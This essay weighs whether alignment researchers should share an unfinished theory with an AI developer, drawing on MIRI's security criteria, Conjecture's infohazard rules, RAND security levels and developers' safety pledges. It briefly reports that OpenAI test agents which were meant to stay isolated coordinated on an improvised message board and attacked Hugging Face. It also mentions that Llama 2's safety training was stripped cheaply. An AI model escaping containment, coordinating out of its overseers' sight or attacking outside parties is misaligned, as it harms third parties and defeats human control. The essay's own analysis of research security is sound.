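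| Level | Research closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep certain ideas secret. Withholding a result is possible, at moderate personal cost. | Random people can't wander through the building. |
| Improving | Some staff understand why secrecy is necessary and work in a closed group with the leaders' approval. | Your little brother can't steal the work. Files are encrypted, and members of closed groups sign nondisclosure agreements. |
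| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it. | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without unusual effort. Staff pass checks like those for a security clearance, and the code runs on guarded machines with no outside connection. |
| Excellent | No level given. | Military-grade security. |

Yudkowsky doubted that a project should try for military-grade security, because he thought it would be hard to trust anyone able to provide it.

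His standards are this high because he expected a period of at least a year in which a project could already build a catastrophic AGI but not yet a safe one. If the code leaked during that time, somebody else could remove the safeguards and run it. He thought that leaked ideas could also be disastrous, and guessed that someone who had the key ideas of a project on course for a safe AGI could build an unsafe one with a tenth of the labour. He gave no calculation for this, and he was describing a nearly finished design, so his guess shouldn't be applied to a notebook with half its definitions missing.

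He also warned that a combined project is only as good as its weaker part. If a group in which everyone accepts closure merges with one in which only some people do, the result is merely "improving". Sharing the researchers' notebook similarly weakens its security, because each new holder is another possible source of a leak. If there is a 20% chance that it leaks from the researchers' own laptops and a 5% chance that it leaks from the company, the combined chance is 24% (1 − 0.80 × 0.95). Most of that risk comes from the laptops of the four researchers, who are worried about the company's security.

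### Which recipient would MIRI accept?

Suppose two more companies, Alder and Birch, ask for the notebook. Alder has guards, encrypted disks and strict background checks, but its engineers never ask how their own plan could fail. Birch's engineers are excellent at finding mistakes in their own reasoning, but they share one password for all the company's files.

If Alder receives the notebook, it will probably be safe from thieves, but Alder's engineers may mistake the incomplete argument for a proof and build an unsafe system. Birch's engineers will probably find the gap, but an outsider could copy the notebook and look for ideas that make AI systems more powerful. We can't tell from either description whether the company has research closure. If Alder rewards its staff for publishing, its guards won't stop an employee from putting the central idea into a conference paper with the managers'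 approval.

MIRI required a security mindset and didn't mention opsec or closure, so Birch meets its wording and Alder doesn't. Opsec and closure depend on what the whole organisation does, not just on how individuals think. An engineer can be very good at finding flaws in an AI design without having any say over how the company handles passwords. This is true even if the engineer notices the shared password, as one might expect given Schneier's view that good security professionals can't switch the habit off.

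MIRI itself had treated them as separate requirements a year earlier. A commenter under Yudkowsky's document quotes MIRI's 2017 account of an "operationally adequate" project, which lists strong opsec and research closure alongside security mindset. MIRI added that it knew of no project that met all the conditions. Those conditions were for a group that was going to build AGI, and Soares may have thought a group asking about deconfusion research needed less. He may also have been using "security mindset" as shorthand for the whole list. Either way, the requirement as he worded it is too weak if the researchers are worried about leaks.

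It does ask for the most important thing, which is the right way of thinking among the engineers. Birch could fix its passwords in a week, but nobody knows how to change the way Alder's engineers think that quickly. An unfinished theory almost certainly contains mistakes, but it may not contain anything useful to a thief. If the four researchers had to choose between these companies today, they should usually prefer Birch and insist that it change its passwords before they send anything.

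### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

The alignment company Conjecture, founded in March 2022, published a detailed set of rules for research closure that July. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to employees, interns and collaborators. It covers only direct hazards to do with AGI capabilities, and leaves out information that might merely embarrass the company. Conjecture gave five examples of what staff must not leak:

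1. code that trains neural networks faster;
2. a new technique that does so;
3. a specific new theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose;
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two matter even though anyone can read about the technique. Conjecture worried that its interest would draw attention to the idea. Similarly, if the company in our example tells people that it badly wants the notebook, they have a reason to want it too.

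The third example comes closest to an unfinished theory, but it is hard to apply. The four researchers don't know whether their definitions will lead to faster training, and Conjecture provided no test for this. It left such cases to the judgement of the people running each project, and advised them to assume a risk until they had checked.

Each project at Conjecture has one of three disclosure levels. Members of a "secret" project can discuss it only with people on a written list. Members of a "private" project can discuss it with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation. Anyone can hear about a "public" project. Conjecture wanted its staff to use the private level sparingly, because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a group.

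At Conjecture, each project's leader chose its secrecy level together with the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Any employee could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to give a good reason if he refused. Projects that might conceivably improve capabilities were to start as secret. Making a secret project private required the agreement of all its members and the coordinator. Making a private project public required every member's consent and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Adding one person to a secret was easier, since members had a chance to object and Leahy settled any disagreement.

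Starting a secret at Conjecture is therefore much easier than ending one. This is sensible for dangerous information, since nobody can take back a release, but it also lets one reluctant member keep a harmless result secret indefinitely.

### Why Conjecture isolated whole projects

Conjecture used a calculation to show why even colleagues shouldn't all know every secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21% (0.95³⁰). With five people, it would be 77%. For 30 people at 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. The calculation assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely. A careless culture would affect everybody, so the exact figures don't mean much, but telling fewer people still lowers the risk of a leak.

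Conjecture isolated whole projects because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. If a project produced a hundred insights and only three were dangerous, its members could in theory discuss the other 97, but they would have to remember which were which in every conversation. Conjecture accepted that its cruder method would hide more than necessary. Project members could make a written list of facts that were safe to share more widely, as long as they all agreed on it.

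By default, people were to share secret and private information aloud and avoid writing it down. Spoken information leaves fewer traces, but this rule would seriously hamper a group working on a half-finished theory, because researchers can't easily check a long argument that nobody has written down. An engineer who has only heard the argument may not remember where the gap was.

### Leaks, spies and costs

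An employee at Conjecture who let a secret slip was supposed to tell the project's leader and the coordinator as soon as possible, before talking again to whoever had heard it. They would then decide together what to do. Conjecture promised to treat mistakes differently from deliberate leaks, for which it would dismiss anyone immediately, including its senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and explain his decision to the people who already knew the secret. If he was the suspect, another executive would take over. The leniency towards mistakes is probably the most useful part, because people who expect to lose their jobs over a slip are likely to hide it.

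Conjecture's rules are meant to prevent accidents. The company said it had not designed them to resist spies, and it left opsec to future policies. It also removed its security procedures from the published version, so outsiders can't judge them. A company that followed the rules would have roughly "adequate" closure on Yudkowsky's scale, provided everyone agreed with them, but the rules don't show whether it has even "improving" opsec.

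Conjecture openly acknowledged that secrecy could isolate its staff. Most were young, many had moved from abroad, and they spent much of their social life talking about work with colleagues. Someone on a secret project would lose a large part of that. The company considered letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project so that the people working on it had someone to talk to. This was partly for security, since a lonely or stressed employee is more likely to reveal secrets. But Conjecture also wrote that people should embrace the difficulty of keeping secrets, and that it should by default avoid employing anyone who found this hard.

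Secrecy also slows research. Conjecture itself estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their entire value comes from sharing them. Yet if an employee meets someone at a social event who has an idea closely related to a secret project, the employee may listen but can't reply with anything from the project, even if they may never meet again. Conjecture called the resulting delay a feature, not a bug. A team may also have to wait weeks for a busy coordinator before consulting someone who could have helped them in an hour.

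Conjecture's rules were a little more open than the ones Taylor remembered at MIRI, because employees could admit to having secret projects. But Conjecture also advised them to avoid implying that such secrets existed, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to be open about the policy when asked directly.

One reason Conjecture published the rules was to persuade others to adopt similar ones, so that organisations could trust each other with secrets. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reports that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything like it. As far as Conjecture knew, one had done so privately. Conjecture had meanwhile decided to publish its research faster and with less polish to get more criticism, except where the information was hazardous.

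It is unclear whether Conjecture still uses the rules in 2026. A lightly edited version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), was still on its website in September 2025, which is some evidence that the company hadn't abandoned them, but organisations often leave old policies online. Critics had warned in *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position on releasing LLMs* that Conjecture might depart radically from its policy, noting that Leahy had already gone from founding an organisation devoted to open research to founding one with very strict secrecy. Someone who shares a theory because of a recipient's rules should therefore ask who can change those rules, and whether the old ones would still apply to what the recipient has already learned.

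### Would today's AI developers qualify?

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, explained them in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*:

- **Level 1** protects against random attacks by individuals.
- **Level 2** protects against most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing emails.
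- **Level 3** protects against fairly well-resourced attackers that aren't states.
- **Level 4** protects against most moderately resourced attacks by states. It may also be enough against a top state for which the company is a low priority.
- **Level 5** protects against the most capable states when they badly want what the company has.

Ladish's example for Level 3 was Lapsus$, a group he described, with slight exaggeration, as teenagers. In 2022 its members stole source code from Nvidia and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. They got in by deceiving people and did not need advanced hacking tools.

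Ladish guessed that most leading AI developers were somewhere between Levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed Level 5, because top states would probably treat them as high-priority targets. According to RAND, the research needed to reach Level 5 might take as long as five years. Ladish roughly guessed that Level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he doubted that any would do it without government help.

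His estimate is more than two and a half years old, and security was improving when he made it. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members to a few dozen people in two years, and it planned to double again. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its model Claude Opus 4, but it did not claim that this would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep isolated during a test attacked the company Hugging Face, so even a leading developer can fail to contain its own AI systems.

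Yudkowsky calls a project's opsec "adequate" only if it can stop major governments from quietly stealing its work, which is roughly RAND's Levels 4 and 5. Leading developers probably still fall short of that. MIRI's wording doesn't require that much security, however. RAND's levels also don't measure a security mindset, so a developer could reach Level 5 and still lack one, as Alder does.

### Weights and ideas

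Ladish was mainly worried about model weights, because whoever steals them can often remove the system's safeguards. His research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model Meta released, for a few hundred dollars.

A developer that secures its weights can still lose ideas when researchers leave. A commenter on Yudkowsky's document pointed out that even adequate closure and excellent opsec can't prevent researchers from quitting and taking what they have learned to a competitor or their own company. A nondisclosure agreement may stop them from repeating an idea, but they will still know which approaches worked. Irving kept OpenAI's secret when he moved to DeepMind, but his new colleagues still benefited from his knowing it.

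Ordinary theft matters for ideas as well, since most people write their ideas down. A state might also learn a theory by listening to someone explain it. Ladish described software that let governments take over an iPhone by sending a message its owner never saw. The phone could then record everything said near it. But attacks like this are expensive, and an incomplete theory of alignment is unlikely to be a high priority for any state.

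For the four researchers, an employee who talks too freely or publishes too soon is a more likely source of a leak than a foreign spy. Protection against ordinary criminals, at about Level 3, is probably enough for the written copy, so they don't need to demand Level 5 before they share the notebook. The remaining protection depends on closure, so they should ask the company how many engineers would read the notebook, whether those engineers could publish work based on it, and what they could take to their next job.

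## What a recipient must be committed to

The company may promise that only three engineers will read the notebook and that none will publish anything from it. Good security would make that promise easier to keep, but it wouldn't limit what the company itself does with the theory, so MIRI also wanted a recipient to have "a commitment to the common good". Soares didn't define the phrase, but Yudkowsky's list of requirements from the year before gives some idea of what it might mean.

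### Good intentions and control

The common-good commitment on Yudkowsky's list covers both the welfare of people alive today and a good long-term future. At his "token" level, nobody on the project openly says that dictatorship would be fine if they were the dictator, and people make vague remarks about democracy and everyone getting a share. At the "improving" level, they have said explicitly that they favour being nice to people, and they would release a cure for cancer if they had one and were able to release it. At the "adequate" level, they would also not act on every idea that seemed good to them, and would first make sure that they didn't destroy humanity themselves.

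Restraint matters because sincere people can be wrong about what is good. MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which a commenter quotes under Yudkowsky's document, warns against rushing to lock in one conception of the best possible future. Doing so would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes in both the conception and its execution. A company that sincerely wanted to benefit everyone but was too sure it knew how would not have an adequate commitment.

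Yudkowsky set the bar this high because he expected the operators of the first AGI to have a veto over every other use of such systems. A company that receives a notebook doesn't get that power, so the four researchers can ask for less. They need the company to commit to using the theory for everyone's benefit, not only its own. In practice, that means using it to make systems safer even when this costs money.

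Trustworthy command is about who has legal and practical control of the results. An engineer may be sincere in asking for the notebook and then lose any say over it when the board changes its plans. Yudkowsky's token level requires only that the people in power don't oppose the very idea of aligning AI. At the improving level, a contract transfers control of the project's code and ideas from the board to a group inside the project that understands alignment. At the adequate level, every board member understands the danger. The board also wouldn't object if the technical leaders had a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone.

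One board member can be in command of an organization by influencing how the others vote. Yudkowsky's example was Elon Musk, who in 2015 apparently wanted OpenAI to give away even superhuman AI. Musk was only one member of OpenAI's board, which he left in 2018, but Yudkowsky thought OpenAI would fail the token level if Musk could sway a majority. A well-meaning team under an untrustworthy board could meet Soares's 2018 conditions, which omit the trustworthy command that MIRI's 2017 list required.

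### Why MIRI also wanted interest

A recipient who isn't trying to answer the question behind a piece of research will take what looks useful and ignore the rest. MIRI had reason to expect this, because most people in the field looked at its researchers "kind of funny" when they said they were excited about logical induction. MIRI valued its newer work for removing confusion, not for engineering power, and admitted it had few demonstrations to show. A company with no interest in removing confusion would search the notebook for something it could build. It might take the definition of "accepts correction" and skip the next three pages, where the researchers explain why they expect to replace it, although engineers who were trying to answer the same question would read those pages first.

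But a recipient can be interested without having goodwill. The pioneers Byrnes worried about might find the definitions fascinating, so this condition only makes sense together with the other two.

Soares asked only for a "professed" interest, which insincere people can easily claim. Suppose 30% of possible recipients are sincere, meaning they would use the theory for the common good even if they lost something by it. Suppose also that 95% of the sincere ones profess an interest in the research, and so do 60% of the others. Of 1,000 possible recipients, 285 sincere ones and 420 others would then profess interest, so a recipient who does so has only about a 40% chance (285/705) of being sincere.

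Now suppose the researchers ask for a substantial commitment, such as having an engineer spend a month full-time working through published deconfusion research before the company sees the notebook. If 70% of the sincere recipients and 10% of the others agree, that leaves 210 sincere recipients and 70 others, so the chance that a recipient who agrees is sincere rises to 75%. All these figures are invented.

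| What the recipient does | Sincere recipients who do it | Others who do it | Chance that the recipient is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professes interest | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Professes none | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Accepts the costly undertaking | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Declines it | 30% | 90% | 12.5% |

So a professed interest is more useful for ruling recipients out than for choosing one. Asking for a month of an engineer's time also turns away 30% of the sincere recipients, perhaps the small ones that can't spare an engineer. The request may also stop working once insincere companies learn that agreeing gets them the theory. If 40% of them agree, the chance that a company that agrees is sincere falls back to 43%.

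### When a commitment is credible

A recipient's commitment is credible if there is good reason to expect that the recipient will keep it when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Four tests help to judge this:

1. What exactly does the recipient promise?
2. Who can change the promise?
3. Who would notice a breach?
4. What would a breach cost?

A good answer to one of these questions can't make up for a bad answer to another. A precise promise gives little protection if the company can rewrite it at any time. The same is true of a contract with heavy penalties when nobody can see what the engineers are doing.

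### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, probably the best-known commitment to the common good by an AI developer, states that the company's primary duty is to humanity. Two of its passages are relevant to sharing research.

The first is the passage in which OpenAI expected to publish less and said that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It fails the first test because it is a forecast, so OpenAI could publish nearly everything or nearly nothing without breaking it. Late in 2018, Jack Clark told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on it.

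The Charter also commits OpenAI to driving the broad adoption of safety research across the AI community. Alignment theory is safety research, so a company that took such a commitment seriously might feel obliged to pass on the four researchers' notebook. Because a commitment to the common good can conflict with a promise of confidentiality, the researchers should settle in advance which takes priority.

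The second, much bolder passage commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It doesn't specify who estimates that chance or who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, so a company that made this commitment would never have to stop competing if it thought all its rivals were careless.

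It is also unclear who can change the promise. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a forum post about the company's restructuring, OpenAI's earlier operating agreement put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions, one of which, according to the state news service Delaware News (2025), is that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is worded more weakly on this point. It requires the company to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use.

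Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, welcomed these conditions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and read them as a renewed promise to stop and assist. But the group pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The certificate does include the mission, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before changing the mission.

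OpenAI has changed this sort of wording before. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in the nine annual tax filings that OpenAI made as a nonprofit, the last of which removed every reference to safety. OpenAI replied that the words had changed to serve the same goal. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, then set out five principles without repeating the promise to stop competing. He made the milder prediction that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed, which is a candid warning to anyone relying on them that they may change.

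Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it still stood by its promise to stop and assist, and what it had done to prepare. A promise does badly on the second test if close observers have to ask whether it is still in force.

OpenAI has stronger evidence to offer on the third test. Its nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. This is good evidence, since outsiders have little reason to trust the approval of a committee that never objects. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to notice a breach also share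 responsibility for the business.

The main weakness of the promise to stop and assist is that OpenAI would lose little by breaking it, as long as it could argue that the trigger had never been met. OpenAI might lose most of its business by keeping it. OpenAI also gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018, because any sacrifice would come years later. The costly undertaking in the numerical example works because the recipient makes its sacrifice before it receives the theory. A promise to make a large sacrifice in the distant future doesn't separate sincere companies from others in the same way.

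### Promising to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, it pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

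A careful company that stops while its rivals carry on may only hand the lead to a less careful one, which is a reasonable argument for the change. But this was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge, and people valued the pledge because it seemed to hold even in that situation. The pledge did well on the first test but failed the second, because Anthropic could withdraw it. The four researchers should expect the same weakness in any policy that a recipient controls alone, however sincerely the recipient adopted it.

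A company may also fail to pause when it wants to. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 forum post, describes the difficulties. The signs of danger are subtle, and people are bad at noticing anything that would force them to give up a major plan. Managers have to find other work for their staff, and employees who fear for their jobs will press to continue. Those who disagree can leave and do the same research elsewhere. A former worker told the post's author that biology labs tend to argue for the lowest safety category they can get away with. One American hospital group claimed to have greatly reduced its serious errors, but only after about eight years of effort.

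A recipient that promises to stop using the notebook if the theory proves faulty could find that promise hard to keep, because its engineers might have built a year's work on the theory by then. The researchers could ask what the engineers would do instead. A company with no answer probably hasn't thought seriously about stopping.

Actual pauses are better evidence of commitment than pledges, because a developer gives something up by pausing. OpenAI paused some training and testing in August 2026, when its model Astra seemed to be approaching a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for the pause but objected that it was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, had envisaged an update before any model reached that level, but OpenAI had not made the update when it declared that Astra had reached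 it.

OpenAI has a second, weaker policy, its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The stronger framework provides for outside evaluations and for stopping further development at the critical level. The weaker one leaves out the stop and only allows OpenAI to ask for outside input. Yet breaking the weaker one exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. A company has a reason to promise less when it knows a court can enforce the promise.

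### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. As ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

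These pledges directly address the third test, where most earlier promises were weak. An evaluator who sits with the engineers might see them using an alignment theory to speed up training, which no outsider would learn from a published policy. The value of this access depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether the company can remove them. As of 7 October, both pledges were less than four weeks old. For now they are evidence of intention, and the first report that embarrasses a company will be a better guide to their value.

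The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor may notice a breach, but the main consequence for the company is then embarrassment. The companies also gave up little by signing, so their signatures are about as informative as a professed interest. If nearly every leading developer signs, the accord can't help anyone choose between them.

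None of these undertakings was designed to protect a borrowed theory. The four researchers would do better with a short contract of their own. It could limit the company to using the notebook in the design it must choose this year, and list the precautions that its engineers may not drop because of the theory. It could also let one of the four read any safety argument that relies on their work, which would give that researcher a chance of noticing a breach. The contract could set damages, and neither side could change it alone. A company that refuses these terms may just have cautious lawyers, but its refusal is still stronger evidence than its stated mission.

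### Should a theory wait for a developer that qualifies?

Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that no AGI project was fit, or close to fit, for a researcher who wanted to contribute to the common good to join. The undertakings above give little reason to think that any developer would meet his standard today. On one view, alignment theorists should therefore withhold their work, because a good theory would make an unfit developer more confident and perhaps more capable, but no more trustworthy. Sharing it would also use up whatever influence the theorists have, since a developer has less reason to improve once it has what it wanted.

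Others reply that the developers are going to build powerful systems anyway, so an idea that never reaches them is wasted. MIRI's summary of 2017 also supports this view. Although MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions, it aimed to share new insights with leading and up-and-coming developers. It also argued that developers must steer from the start towards designs that are easy to understand, because it expected most other designs to need years of extra work before anyone could align them. If that is right, a theory withheld until a trustworthy company appears may come too late to use.

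The two sides are partly answering different questions: whether a company is fit to build AGI, and whether its system will be safer if it has the theory. The four researchers can't decide the first, and a company that falls far short of Yudkowsky's standard can still make good use of a notebook.

Another set of invented figures illustrates the second question. Suppose the company will build its system whatever the researchers do. With the theory, a sincere company would cut the risk of disaster by two percentage points, and an insincere one would misuse it and raise the risk by one. Sharing then lowers the risk on average if the chance of sincerity is above one in three. At the original 30%, the researchers should keep the notebook to themselves. At 40%, after the company has professed an interest, sending it is slightly better, and at 75% it is clearly better. But if misuse would add six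 points instead of one, sharing would only break even at 75%.

This favours the second side for most alignment theories, which are unlikely to do much harm in the wrong hands, but the first side for a theory that might greatly advance capabilities. It also means that someone who thinks no developer qualifies still has to show that an imperfect recipient would do more harm than good with the theory.

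### The danger of secrecy inside a developer

Some people who worry about AI have come to think a developer's secrecy is itself a danger. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 forum post, argues that the first AGI will by default stay secret for some months. Only a few dozen people would then check whether it was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The author thought the most likely result was a dangerous system that this small group believed to be safe. Even if the system were safe, its owners would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

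The author used to oppose openness, believing it would set off a race that the least careful competitor would win, but now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that foreign governments will find out whatever the public knows. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project's work even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

Under the post's proposal, developers would keep the model weights secret but publish what their best systems can do and a "safety case", a document that explains why they think a system isn't dangerous. They would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models they use internally. The author guesses that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the work, but accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner and is not confident in the whole argument.

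One commenter doubted that openness would do much about power. The commenter argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold the power, and that the American government would probably just take control if the public were told. This is a serious objection to the claim about power, but it doesn't affect the claim about errors, because additional readers can find mistakes in a safety case even if they have no say in what happens next.

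The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 somewhat supports the claim about errors. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that agents from separate tests were talking on an improvised message board, but didn't understand what it meant. In late June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack. Insiders had the evidence and failed to see its importance, but this doesn't prove that independent researchers would have caught the problem earlier, because the outsider who noticed was the victim.

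This complicates the demand for confidentiality for the four researchers. If the company relies on their argument about correction but has promised never to reveal it, the published safety case will omit the part of the argument that has a gap, and nobody outside will be able to find the gap. The researchers could let the company publish the argument wherever it relies on it. If they think the argument is too dangerous to publish, they should forbid the company to use it as a reason for calling its system safe.

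## Sharing with a few people, and who decides

A contract can bind the company, but it doesn't determine who may sign it for the researchers. All four have a copy of the notebook, so any one of them can make it public by posting it online, even if the other three think it should stay private.

### Why one person's judgement is a poor guide

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people want to do good and any one of them can take a step that affects everyone. The person who acts will tend to be the one who is most optimistic about the step, and that optimism is often mistaken. The group therefore acts too often, even if all its members are careful and unselfish.

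Suppose five people hold a result that should stay private, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With twenty people, it is 88%. If the five agree to follow a majority vote, at least three must make the mistake for the result to be released, and the chance of that is about 0.9% (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵).

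These figures assume that the five make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same argument, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the vote will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as one person would be. Four researchers who have worked on the same theory for two years probably share many of their mistakes, so they might learn more from one outsider than from asking each other again.

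A group can also make the opposite mistake and withhold a result it should release. Suppose the result would be useful to everyone, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing its release. If any one of them can veto the release, they will withhold the result 41% of the time.

| Who can release the result | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that a useful result stays private |
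|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

MIRI's closed retreats gave every participant a veto, and so did Conjecture's rule for making a private project public. If harmful and useful results are equally common, requiring everyone's consent is better than a majority vote only when releasing a harmful result is at least 47 times as bad as withholding a useful one. That may be true of instructions for making a pathogen, but it seems unlikely for most unfinished theories of alignment, because past alignment papers seem to have done little to advance capabilities, with the possible exception of those on RLHF.

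Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which discourages people in this position from acting alone on their own judgement. Someone who can't consult the others can still ask what they would probably do. If an idea seems dangerous and easy to find, and nobody has published it, other people may have found it and kept quiet, though they may instead have thought it worthless.

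### What other fields do

People who work on pathogens, computer security and nuclear technology have argued for decades about research that has both good and harmful uses. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues drew on those fields to advise AI developers. They point out that a developer can share its work with only screened applicants, safety researchers or a few named people, and can choose when to share it.

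Wasil and colleagues also apply the unilateralist's curse to the readers of research. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are very careful, the careless 10% may be the most likely to build and release a powerful system. Giving information to everyone therefore disproportionately helps the careless groups. But Wasil and colleagues accept that a clumsy policy for restricting access could also shut out the safety researchers who would have found the flaws.

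They recommended that a board drawn from the developer's safety and security teams review risky releases. Researchers would answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing or sharing anything, and would store withheld findings in a private repository that records the date. A dated record lets researchers prove later that they had a result first, which removes one of the main reasons to rush to publish.

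The history of nuclear physics has examples of both the curse and this kind of remedy. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released when uranium splits, because these would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then published too. The next year, American physicists set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Papers too sensitive to print kept their original submission dates, so their authors didn't lose credit for being first. *Physical Review* received a report of the discovery of plutonium in January 1941 and printed it in 1946 with the original date. This worked because there were few laboratories and journals and a war was on, whereas an alignment researcher can post an idea on a forum in a minute without asking an editor.

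Biologists found it harder to share with selected people. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two groups to leave details out of papers on how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The full details were to go only to people who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for choosing and reaching them. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and supported publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. At least a third of the experts were therefore wrong about the second paper after months of argument, whichever side was right, which suggests that an error rate of 10% may be optimistic.

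Computer security has a simpler custom. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the maker has fixed it. The deadline keeps the maker from delaying indefinitely. The custom doesn't carry over directly to AI research, because no one can make a dangerous idea harmless in 90 days. But if the four researchers send the notebook to reviewers, they could still set a date for everyone to decide again whether to release it more widely.

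### A circle of people who have promised

Soares later supported a looser arrangement than MIRI's 2018 rule. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he wrote that he would welcome a network of people across different organisations who promised not to use their insights to advance capabilities and could then share freely with each other. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to any insight that would advance capabilities much, and that secrecy would stop the field from growing. But if the field became good enough to matter for safety, he expected it to come across serious capability gains first, and thought researchers should start keeping their work private before then. He thought keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important.

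Such a network would let researchers get the criticism an unfinished theory most needs without publishing. But the promise is hard to apply because people disagree about what advances capabilities. The alignment researchers who developed RLHF could have made this promise sincerely and believed they were keeping it.

It is also unclear who would decide when the field should go private. One commenter suggested going "dark once it feels like you're really getting somewhere", then working only with people who had signed a nondisclosure agreement or at least promised to keep to one. The commenter also proposed central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. They admitted that this plan would make research less efficient and asked for better ideas. The plan is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because if each researcher goes private when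 it feels right, the last to do so will already have published what the others are hiding.

Another commenter thought that people underestimate the harm done by secrecy because they think of interpretability as a search for one big insight. Much of it consists of tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes, as happened with cars. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. This is a good argument against hiding software, but a weaker one against hiding the notebook, which nobody can use yet. Even so, the notebook's definitions would also improve if more people tried them on examples.

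Conjecture's rules required trusted outsiders to approve each release. Leahy had found it hard to contain risky ideas at EleutherAI, an open online research community, and wanted any spread of information to be intentional. Outside reviewers are also more independent, because they are less likely to share the company's mistakes.

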